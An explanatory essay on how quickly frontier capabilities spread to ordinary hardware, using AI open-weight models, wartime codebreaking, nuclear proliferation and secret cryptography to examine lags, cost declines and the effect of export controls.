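# How Fast Frontier Capabilities Spread from One-Off Machines to Ordinary Hardware

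## What it means for a capability to spread, and how the delay is measured

Many technical capabilities begin in one expensive machine or secret programme and end up on equipment that anyone can buy. Codebreaking, encryption, supercomputing, armed drones and master-level chess have all spread this way since the 1940s, at very different speeds, and AI models are now doing the same. Economists call this diffusion, and people who work on weapons tend to call it proliferation. Its speed matters to governments because it determines how long they have to build defences, pass laws or reach agreements with rivals before a capability comes into general use.

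A *bespoke system* is a machine or model built once, or in small numbers, at a cost only a state or a very large firm can afford. *Commodity hardware* is mass-produced equipment that an individual or small organisation can buy without special permission, such as a laptop or a graphics card. The *lag* is the time from the first demonstration of a capability until someone matches it. A figure for the lag is incomplete unless the writer also says who matched the capability and on what hardware. Writers often leave both out, and so quote one kind of lag as if it were another.

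### Three different lags

The *lag to a rival* ends when a competing state or firm of similar means has the capability. Cold War analysts worried mostly about this lag. The American diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton cites a 1986 report in which the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind the American one (*Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, 2025).

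Two more lags apply to AI, one to open weights and one to home hardware. Training a model produces its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. The public can use a *closed model* only through its developer's service. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so others can run and alter the model. The *lag to open weights* ends when a model that anyone can download matches the capability, whatever hardware it needs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that this lag averaged four months for January to May 2026. The *lag to home hardware* ends when a model with the capability can run on a machine an individual can own. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated this lag at six to twelve months for a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500.

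The four-month figure does not measure what people can do at home. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). The gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding such a model without further compression would take about thirty cards. Epoch AI's home-hardware estimate covers only small models, up to about 40 billion weights, and assumes each weight is compressed to roughly half a byte. In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Ahmad Osman expects it to take about 18 months before a model running on one card can match GLM 5.2, among the largest open-weight models of 2026. That is a practitioner's forecast, but it gives an idea of the delay between a capability becoming available to download and becoming usable on home hardware.

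The term *adaptation buffer*, which policy writers now use for the whole interval, has the same ambiguity. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy analyst Helen Toner uses it for the gap between frontier models and widely available ones, a limited period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. She describes both a delay of months or years before open equivalents appear and a couple of years between needing a world-class computing cluster and needing only a gaming chip. When the buffer ends depends on the threat, because a criminal group that can rent a server is dangerous as soon as an open model can be downloaded, while a lone attacker has to wait until an equivalent runs on a home computer.

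Even with the actor and the hardware fixed, the measured delay depends on what counts as a match. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day in its period and found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the same data give six months. Both figures are probably too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests and the leading laboratories do not always release their strongest models. If a programme is wholly secret, outsiders also start counting too late, because they do not know that the first demonstration has happened.

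Tests with a maximum score introduce another bias. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that the scores of two models improving at different speeds will converge on any such test, because the leader approaches the maximum first. This happens even if the difference in what the models can do isn't shrinking.

A lag also looks backwards, and it need not equal the time a follower would take to draw level. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, defines *catch-up time* as the number of months a leader could stand still and remain ahead. In Gan's model the follower advances through its own research and through what it picks up from the leader, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. Suppose that at the start the follower picks up *u* times as much progress from the leader as it makes by itself. If it was keeping pace before the leader stopped, then

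catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

which is greater than 1 for any positive *u*. With *u* at about 3.9 the ratio is 2, and a follower six months behind needs twelve months. Gan took the six and the twelve from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked back to *u*, so the doubling itself is an illustration and no one has measured it.

### Making, copying and running

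Creating a capability can cost far more than copying or using it, and AI is an extreme case. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation), while running the finished model takes only a few. Copying the model costs far less than either because it is a file, so nearly all of the developer's cost is in making the first copy.

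With nuclear weapons, by contrast, a spy who copies a bomb design still needs enriched uranium, and more of it for each additional bomb. Enriched uranium is a *choke point*, an input that is hard to make, hard to replace and controlled by few suppliers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* credits this bottleneck with making nuclear controls at least partly enforceable, though at enormous cost. Toner asks readers to imagine that better techniques kept reducing the amount of uranium a weapon needs. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

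A few GPUs can serve only a few users, and serving millions takes many more. After the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access to its own service, presumably because it lacked chips, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Having a technology also doesn't mean using it. Merton recounts that Xerox sold 4,000 photocopiers to the Soviet Union, and that a 1975 survey found 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copying drawings by hand. For AI, Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) likewise separates the date someone obtains a model's weights from the date they can use them effectively.

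### Four routes, and what governments can block

Capabilities spread in four ways. Hardware gets cheaper, so the same calculation costs less. Methods improve, so the same result needs less calculation; in AI this is usually called *algorithmic progress*, although better training data may account for most of it. Someone copies or steals the original system, or trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. Finally, the owner may choose to publish the system.

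A newcomer needs only one of these routes to succeed. Commey models the wait as the time until the first route succeeds, assuming that the routes are independent and that each has a constant chance of success per month, so their rates add. If theft would take two years on average and independent development one year, the average wait is eight months. If a government stopped theft altogether, the average wait would rise to twelve months. The wait also differs between actors. A state agency may be able to steal a model, distil it or buy access through an intermediary, while a small organisation trying to defend its network can do none of these. Commey argues that withholding a model may therefore delay the defender more than the attacker.

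Secrecy hides methods and hinders copying and publication. At its strictest, it also hides the fact that the capability exists, so rivals do not learn that it is worth attempting. It does not stop hardware prices from falling or outsiders from finding the same method independently.

An *export control* is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending a good, or knowledge about it, to certain countries or buyers. The United States first imposed such controls in peacetime through the Export Control Act of 1949. According to Merton, it then gave priority to goods of clear military use, followed by civilian goods that might strengthen an adversary's industrial base. Controls work best at a choke point. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs over $100 million. A government that can stop those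 sales raises the cost of making chips for everyone it excludes. Toner thinks export controls are useless for preventing someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. On this view, they mainly affect the lag to a rival.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2025) argues that falling cost is what spreads technology despite efforts to keep a monopoly on it. A country can extend its monopoly for a while but not indefinitely, the review says, and policymakers too often treat the time gained as an end in itself. It makes an exception for technologies where scale is essential, because an actor without the capital or raw materials for large deployments gains less from them.

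### The arithmetic of falling cost

If the cost of making something halves at regular intervals, the time until a given buyer can afford it is

time = halving time × log₂(starting cost ÷ affordable cost)

If a capability costs $10 million to create, that cost must fall by a factor of 10,000 before a hobbyist with $1,000 can afford it. This takes about 13.3 halvings, since log₂(10,000) is about 13.3. The delay is 26.6 years if the cost halves every 24 months, 13.3 years if it halves every 12 months, and 6.6 years if it halves every six months.

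*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, hardware alone halves the cost of a given amount of *compute*, or processing power, about every 24 months. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given language-model result, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compiles three estimates of its halving time, at 8, 6 and 7½ months. When both trends run together, their rates of halving add, so an eight-month halving from methods and a 24-month halving from hardware give a combined halving time of six months (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6).

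Other estimates suggest faster progress but are much less certain. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold each year, halving every 3.6 months, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. A weighted average in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies a halving every two months. By these estimates, if only methods improve, the hobbyist's wait could be anywhere from a little over two years to thirteen years.

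A single halving time can mislead for two reasons. First, gains from better methods can depend on scale, so a rate measured on big models may not hold for small ones. Epoch AI's essay cites experiments in which a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one on small training runs and 26 times less on runs thirty times larger. Second, some of what researchers record as better methods is copying from existing models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute, but it needed a teacher that had already been trained.

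The formula gives the time until someone can afford to *make* the capability. Once a developer posts the weights, people who only want to run the model no longer have to make it. The developer has already spent the $10 million, and everyone else needs only a download and a suitable machine. If the model fits on a computer they already own, there is no wait. If it doesn't, the formula still applies to the cost of running it, but fewer halvings are needed. Getting a one-terabyte model down to 32 gigabytes takes about five, compared with thirteen for the cost of making it. Barnett classes the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and notes that nobody yet knows how to verify that all copies of a model are gone.

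### The comparison nobody observes

Whether secrecy or an export control did any good is a harder question than how long the lag was. The effect of a control is a difference:

effect = lag with the control − lag there would have been without it

We can observe only how long a lag lasted with export controls in place, not how long it would have lasted without them. The Soviet chip industry trailed by eight or nine years under Western export controls, but the CIA's analysts judged that the controls were only "possibly" a factor and attributed more of the lag to Soviet production and management.

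It also helps to know which lag a control is meant to lengthen. Toner told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there had been little clarity or agreement about the goal of America's chip controls on China, or about how to tell whether they were working.

Researchers can't observe how the same country would have developed without controls, so they use substitutes. They can compare a controlled country with a similar one that faced no controls, but countries differ in many other ways, as the Soviet case shows. They can also compare the years before and after a rule, which works better when the rule comes as a surprise. Otherwise buyers stockpile in advance, and the effect appears late and is hard to separate from other changes in the meantime. Governments also tend to pick targets that were already advancing fast, which makes a control look weaker than it was.

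A researcher can also try to reconstruct what would have happened without export controls. AI Frontiers does this for China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, which would have received an extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 had the Dutch government not blocked the sale under American pressure. The blocked sale is certain, but the rest of the argument is a series of likelihoods. SMIC would probably have bought more machines, the state would probably have invested more and Western firms less, and China would probably have become second only to Taiwan's TSMC in advanced AI chips. Each step is plausible, but the last is much less certain than the first. The same analysis found nearly the opposite for Chinese AI models, whose improvement the controls had not seriously slowed as of mid-2025, so even one set of rules has no single effect to measure.

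The remaining kind of evidence is insiders' accounts. Merton considers the Soviet Union's effort to lobby against export controls perhaps the strongest indirect sign that they worked. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". People in his position stand to benefit if the rules are relaxed, but they also know things that outsiders do not. Such complaints are good evidence that a control hurts, but they do not show how many months of delay it causes.

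## 1943 onwards: Secret codebreaking machines and the atomic bomb

During the Second World War, Britain built electronic codebreaking machines called Colossus, and the United States built the atomic bomb. Both were custom-built, and both governments tried to keep them secret. Britain hid Colossus for about thirty years, but other people developed electronic computers without it. Soviet spies obtained secrets of the bomb, yet eighty years later only nine states have nuclear weapons.

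### What Colossus did

German army commanders sent their most important radio messages by teleprinter, through a cipher machine made by Lorenz. The British called the cipher Tunny. The teleprinter represented each letter as five on-or-off signals, and the cipher machine added further signals generated by its twelve wheels. A receiving machine with its wheels in the same positions added the same signals again, which cancelled them out. To read an intercepted message, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park needed the pattern of pins on each wheel and its starting position.

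In November 1942 the mathematician Bill Tutte found a way to work out the wheels' starting positions by counting. Five of the wheels, called the chi wheels, moved one step with every letter. Another five moved irregularly, and they added the same letter twice in a row whenever they stood still. So Tutte looked at the changes from one letter to the next, where the irregular wheels often made no difference. He compared the changes in the intercepted message with those that the first two chi wheels would produce. The two agreed about 55 percent of the time if the starting positions were right, and about 50 percent if they were wrong. In a message of 10,000 letters, that is 5,500 agreements against 5,000, while chance typically shifts the total by only about 50. The two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so there were 41 × 31 = 1,271 pairs to try before moving on to the other three chi wheels.

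Max Newman, who led the work on machines, estimated that doing these sums by hand could take several hundred years for one long message, according to Jack Copeland's history *Colossus*. Newman's first machine ran two loops of paper tape side by side, and the tapes stretched, tore and slipped out of step. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office telephone engineer, replaced one tape with electronic circuits that imitated the German wheels. His first Colossus had about 1,600 valves, glass tubes that acted as very fast switches, and read the remaining tape at 5,000 characters per second. At that speed, trying all 1,271 pairs on a 10,000-letter message takes about 42 minutes. Later models tested five positions at once, cutting the time to under nine minutes.

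Bletchley Park first used Colossus on a message on 5 February 1944 and had ten of the machines when Germany surrendered. They only produced counts, which people used to work out the wheel settings. Other staff then completed the decryption by hand and on separate equipment.

### What thirty years of secrecy protected

After the war Churchill ordered the Colossus machines broken up, and the Official Secrets Act barred everyone who had worked on them from discussing them. But GCHQ, the agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, kept two and ran the last one until about 1960. The government released photographs in 1975. By 1983 it had allowed Flowers to describe the hardware of the first machine, but not its purpose or "the weaknesses which led to our successes". The United States declassified documents on its purpose in 1996, and Britain released the codebreakers' own 500-page report in June 2000.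 The machine's existence had stayed secret for about 31 years, and the full method for 56.

In 1943 the US Army commissioned ENIAC, an electronic machine for calculating the paths of artillery shells. It was working by the end of 1945, about two years after Colossus first ran, and the Americans publicised it almost at once. If an ally counts as a rival, the lag to a rival for large-scale electronic computing was about two years.

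Other Americans were attempting electronic codebreaking in secret. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) describes an Army machine called the Freak, which combined electronic counters with paper tape. An engineer began it in mid-1942, before Flowers proposed Colossus, and the Army gave up on it two years later because it never worked reliably. Another American machine, the Superscritcher, had more than 3,500 valves but came too late to be useful. Britain was ahead because Post Office engineers knew how to use large numbers of valves reliably and worked beside cryptographers who knew exactly what to count. Secrecy protected neither advantage after 1945, when anyone could learn the engineering from ENIAC.

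The codebreakers also took what they knew into new jobs. Newman had racks of Colossus parts shipped to Manchester University, where in June 1948 his team became the first to run a program stored in a computer's own memory. Alan Turing, who had seen what Flowers's electronics could do, designed another stored-program computer for the National Physical Laboratory. A pilot version ran in 1950 and led to a successful commercial model.

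Copeland calls Churchill's order a blow to science and British industry, because engineers could have adapted the machines for peacetime research. Haigh and Priestley disagree. They point out that much of Colossus was hard-wired to match the Lorenz wheels, and they quote a June 1945 memo in which Newman saw "no further use" for the machines once work on the German traffic ended. He wanted to keep two as specimens and save the counters and tape readers for new computers. Newman's memo is better evidence than a guess about what engineers might have done, so Britain probably lost little computing power through the secrecy. The secrecy did deny Flowers recognition, because he had to stay silent while ENIAC received the acclaim.

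GCHQ gained more from keeping Colossus secret than anyone lost. It knew how cipher machines like the Lorenz could fail, and it switched its own most sensitive diplomatic traffic to one-time pads, rolls of random key that the sender and receiver use only once. Governments that didn't know about Colossus had less reason to be careful. Copeland speculates that Britain may even have sold captured Lorenz machines abroad and read the resulting messages, though he has no documents to show it. Keeping a cipher's weakness secret is useful for as long as somebody uses the cipher. GCHQ also kept its later discoveries in cryptography secret at first.

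### Colossus against the PC

In November 2007 volunteers who had rebuilt a Colossus raced it against the public. In *A Colossal Challenge*, the organisers Clark and Sale (2007) planned to broadcast messages from Germany in a genuine Lorenz cipher and invited anyone to break them before Colossus did. At the easiest level entrants had to find only the chi wheels' starting positions, while at the hardest they were given no hints.

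Joachim Schueth, a German radio amateur, won with a program he wrote himself. In NetBSD's interview *Beating Colossus*, he says his 1.4 GHz laptop took 46 seconds on the hardest message and Colossus took three and a half hours, which makes the laptop about 270 times faster. Digital Trends' *Geek Beats Colossus* reports that Colossus started at 08:55 and finished at 13:15, and that two valves blew during the run. A simulated Colossus on a modern computer had the answer by mid-morning. The 46 seconds covers only the computing. According to *Reconstructed WW II Code Cracker Colossus Defeated* (2007), Schueth read the message two hours after he received the noisy transmission.

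Schueth also thought Colossus would have had a real chance in the contest twenty years earlier. His program processed 1.2 million characters per second, 240 times the speed of Colossus's tape. Dividing his laptop's clock speed by 240 gives about 5.8 MHz, the speed at which the contest would have been even. On that estimate, an ordinary home computer could match Colossus by the late 1980s, a lag of a little over forty years. A security consultant, Alexander, told a cryptography mailing list that the rebuilt Colossus was twice as fast as a Pentium PC, which would make the lag about fifty years. He was repeating a claim without details of the program, and a better program might have changed the result.

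Both figures depend on the falling cost of hardware, which secrecy did not slow. A home computer owner in 1988 still could not have looked up how to break Tunny, because Britain had not released the method. This hardly mattered by then, since the wartime traffic mainly interested historians.

### How quickly other states got the bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Seven other states have since carried out acknowledged tests.

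| State | First test | Years after the American test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 |
| France | February 1960 | 15 |
| China | October 1964 | 19 |
| India | May 1974 | 29 |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 53 |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61 |

Israel has never acknowledged a test, although most analysts believe it has had weapons since the 1960s. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. The last column measures each state's lag behind the United States. Several states started decades later, so the lag doesn't show how long they worked on their bombs.

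The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than American experts had expected. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes an assessment that considered each country's motives, scientists, industry and access to uranium, and estimated that the Soviet Union would need five years from 1946. In 1948, Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had run one of the main wartime bomb laboratories, told a reporter that the Soviets would need until at least 1952, and added, "I won't be surprised if they don't get it before 1970."

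These forecasters did not know that the Soviet Union had spies inside Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Security staff there tapped telephones and opened letters, but *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) notes that they caught no spies and that nobody spoke of any for the first five years of the atomic age.

Estimates of the time that spies saved the Soviet bomb programme range from months to about two years. David Holloway, a historian of the programme, believes stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from it, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, wrote that espionage had supplied "very important guidelines for our research". The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years, and MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, gives one to two years as the consensus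 of historians and Russian physicists.

If spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, its first test would otherwise have come in 1950 or 1951, and the five-year forecast would have been roughly correct for a country working alone. The two-year figure is less certain, because a stolen design saves time only if the design is what holds the programme up, and the Soviets also lacked materials for their early reactor plans. According to The New York Review of Books, one type of reactor needed heavy water that they didn't have, and the other needed far more uranium than they could obtain. MiGFlug adds that Soviet physicists had their own lighter bomb design, but the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria rejected it in favour of an exact copy of the American one. On that account, the spies' information served partly to assure the Soviets that their first attempt would work.

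### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The next spring the Livermore laboratory in California began testing how far a country could get toward a bomb without secret information. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' term for the next unknown country to acquire the bomb. Its reports are still heavily censored, but the National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released.

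Livermore began with two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them was a weapons designer. They could read all the open literature and ask for unclassified technical help, including computing, but they had to avoid classified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one could give them a hint through a facial expression.

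The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it took three. The physicists worked part-time, according to Robert Fulton's State Department memorandum *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, and the laboratory counted about three person-years of effort in total. Livermore concluded that their design was credible. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the reports, told the two remaining physicists that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", which Dobson took to mean an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

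The result has limits, because nobody built the device and the physicists were unusually capable. The laboratory judged them to be in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. He also thought that even stolen blueprints would convey less than most people imagined, because much of a weapons designer's skill comes from practice. The physicists acknowledged two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They could draw on twenty years of published research, and they knew from the start that a bomb could be made. Every government knew that too after Hiroshima, so classification could no longer keep it secret.

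The released pages also contain a rough budget, in which most of the cost of an Nth country's weapon is in producing the nuclear material. The plants would cost around $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Three young physicists could do the design, but the country would still need an industry to produce the material.

### Why so few states have built one

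A bomb needs *fissile material*, uranium or plutonium of a kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making this material is the hardest step, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). A state can make plutonium in a reactor, or it can enrich natural uranium, which means raising the share of the rare form that can sustain such a reaction. Because fissile material is so hard to make, the weapons mostly did not spread even though knowledge of their design did. People have this difficulty in mind when they compare advanced AI chips with uranium.

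Uranium enrichment has become much less of a choke point since 1945. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes a comparison by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist who had advised the State Department. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant with gas centrifuges, machines that separate the two forms of uranium by spinning them. Such a plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

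*Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012) found that later nuclear weapons programmes took longer than earlier ones. Seven countries began dedicated weapons projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's case was unresolved.

Hymans, a political scientist, blames management for most of the slowdown. Nuclear research needs large teams of scientists who cooperate and can admit when something isn't working. The early projects mostly allowed this, even under Stalin, but many later ones were run by governments through fear and political favour. In Iraq in 1987, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid,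 and was told he had 45 days. In the rush, an expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. Mark Hibbs, who reviewed Hymans's book for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), adds that Kamel abruptly switched the programme from one enrichment method to another.

Libya is the clearest case of a state that had the equipment and could not use it. It bought everything offered by A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology. When inspectors arrived after Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, much of the equipment was still in packing crates.

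Hymans argues that the early states did not succeed simply because they were richer and more advanced, since China succeeded while it was very poor, and Iraq and Libya failed despite their oil money. He also argues persuasively that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not explain the slowdown, which began at least twenty years before the treaty's inspections and export lists became formidable in the 1990s. However, his 17-year average is based on only three programmes. He also concedes that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure, so a programme could be judged badly managed just because it failed.

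### Do supplier controls still matter?

Kemp thinks governments rely too much on controlling technology. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export rules could block, and that a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. He studied the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that technology was once a real barrier, but that this barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s. Many countries that developed centrifuges on their own, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp concludes that governments should address the reasons states want a bomb, such as fear of their neighbours or a desire for status.

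Supplier controls still have some use. The former diplomat Peter Jenkins reads Kemp as asking for a change of balance, with less reliance on restricting supply. Kemp accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own institutions, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. Being unable to buy a part may set a badly run state back by years, even if a well-run one could replace it. Controls can also expose a programme. According to Hymans, Kamel shopped so openly on the black market that even the least attentive watchdogs had begun to notice by the end of the 1980s.

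The way states acquired centrifuges also supports controls more than Kemp's argument suggests. Wood and colleagues trace centrifuge technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Those governments sought foreign help with a technology that, in Kemp's view, nearly any state could develop at home. Their purchases show that controls let a lot through, but also that foreign suppliers were worth policing.

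Kemp is probably right about what a competent state could do today, and Hymans gives the best account of why some determined states failed. Supplier controls seem to have added delay for the weaker programmes, but they came too late to have started the slowdown. They have also needed upkeep, and governments had to strengthen the nuclear regime considerably in the 1990s. This contradicts the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's claim that the regime, once built, did not need rebuilding every few years.

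The evidence is firmer on how long each kind of barrier lasted. Secrecy did not keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside Los Alamos during the war. By 1967, three newcomers had worked out a design from published sources. Making fissile material remained a serious technical barrier for thirty to forty years after Hiroshima, even by Kemp's dates.

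## 1970–2017: Secret cryptography, limits on encryption exports and leaked hacking tools

A stolen bomb design is of little use without uranium, but a new cipher, or a way of breaking one, is only an idea. It fits on a few sheets of paper, and anyone clever enough can come up with it independently. GCHQ had such an idea in 1970, and outsiders reached it about six years later. IBM had another by 1974 and kept it quiet after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. Outsiders took about sixteen years to reach that one.

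### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages, so armed forces had to make keys in bulk and deliver them safely. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, assumed like everyone else that this was unavoidable until he read a wartime Bell Telephone report. In the scheme it described, the person receiving a call would add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the callers had agreed on nothing in advance. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and proving within minutes that in theory it could. The method in his January 1970 report relied on look-up tables far too large to build.

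His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. In Cocks's *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can encrypt a message with it, but decrypting the message requires the two primes, and Cocks knew of no quick way to recover them. Two months later Malcolm Williamson proposed a different scheme, which he later simplified into a way for two strangers to agree on a key in public. Suppose they openly choose the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 6, raises 3 to that power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The other secretly picks 7 and in the same way sends 11. The first then raises 11 to the power 6, the second raises 15 to the power 7, and both divide by 17 to get a remainder of 8, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11, but neither secret number.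 With numbers this small the eavesdropper can try every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, presented the general idea in June 1976 and published Williamson's simplified method that November. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described essentially Cocks's method, which became known as RSA after their initials. The public researchers trailed GCHQ by six years and five months on the general idea and by less than three and a half years on RSA. Williamson had written up his simplified method only in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published theirs, though Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997, according to NSA's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

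GCHQ made little use of its lead. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), Williamson admits that he has "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove the method secure. He also estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Mathematicians outside GCHQ were already publishing work on how hard such calculations must be, but Williamson regretted that he lacked the background to follow it, and secrecy made it harder to ask them. Nobody has since proved the method secure. In December 2026, the American AI laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

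The Americans had doubts too. An internal NSA history written in 1981 lists as drawbacks that the keys were very long, that one error could ruin a whole message and that anyone could pretend to be the sender. Its author was "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future". Diffie and Hellman had already proposed digital signatures, which deal with impostors, and Ellis mentions nothing similar in his account of GCHQ's work. The NSA later used RSA in its own secure telephones. In this case secrecy gave the people who had the idea a lead of a few years, during which they were unsure what to do with it.

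### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s, a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's cipher became the American government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES scrambles each 64-bit block of a message sixteen times using a 56-bit key. The government published the whole cipher so that anyone could use it, but kept the reasons for its design secret.

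One reason was an attack that IBM's designers called the "T attack", now known as differential cryptanalysis. Each round of DES adds unknown key bits, which make a single message hard to follow. The attacker therefore takes two messages that differ in a known way and follows only the difference between them. The same key bits are added to both messages, so they cancel out, much as adding the same signal twice cancelled out in the Lorenz cipher. The remaining uncertainty comes from eight look-up tables, each of which turns six bits into four. If these tables were perfectly even, each of the 16 possible output differences would occur for two of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference. In one table, a certain input difference produces the same output difference for eight of the 32 pairs. The attacker can use such likely differences to predict the outcome of successive rounds, and when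 the final difference matches the prediction, it reveals part of the key.

The designers made those bets as hard to win as they could. Coppersmith explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they allowed no bet a better chance than eight in 32, or one in four. They also arranged the wiring so that an attacker would have to win at least 1.6 bets per round on average. An attack has to get through about twelve rounds this way, which takes at least 19 bets. If the bets were independent, which is only roughly true, the chance of winning them all would be at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about one in 275 billion. The best published attack needed the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which made it useless in practice.

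Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, says that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. He says they kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because the technique worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have weakened America's lead over other countries. Biham and Shamir published it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), where they broke a version of DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a PC. The lag was sixteen years, or fourteen if it ended in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against another cipher.

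### Why one secret lasted longer

Public-key cryptography solved a problem that many outsiders already recognized. Businesses were connecting their computers and could not send couriers with keys to every possible customer. Diffie and Hellman could see the problem without knowing anything about GCHQ, and after they published the idea, the MIT group found a good method in less than a year.

Far fewer people were trying to break modern ciphers, and they had little to practise on. Everybody studied DES, but IBM had designed it to withstand differential cryptanalysis, the attack that outsiders had yet to discover, which is partly why the secret lasted. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published FEAL, a cipher much more vulnerable to that attack. Den Boer attacked FEAL within a year, and Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, credit the cipher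 with prompting the first version of their method. Public research took sixteen years to catch up with IBM, but only about three once a suitable cipher was available.

Because the designers would not explain their look-up tables, critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. A Senate committee investigated in 1977 and cleared the agency, but did not convince many academics. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to show that the designers had been hiding a strength. How much intelligence the NSA gained from its years of extra knowledge is still not public.

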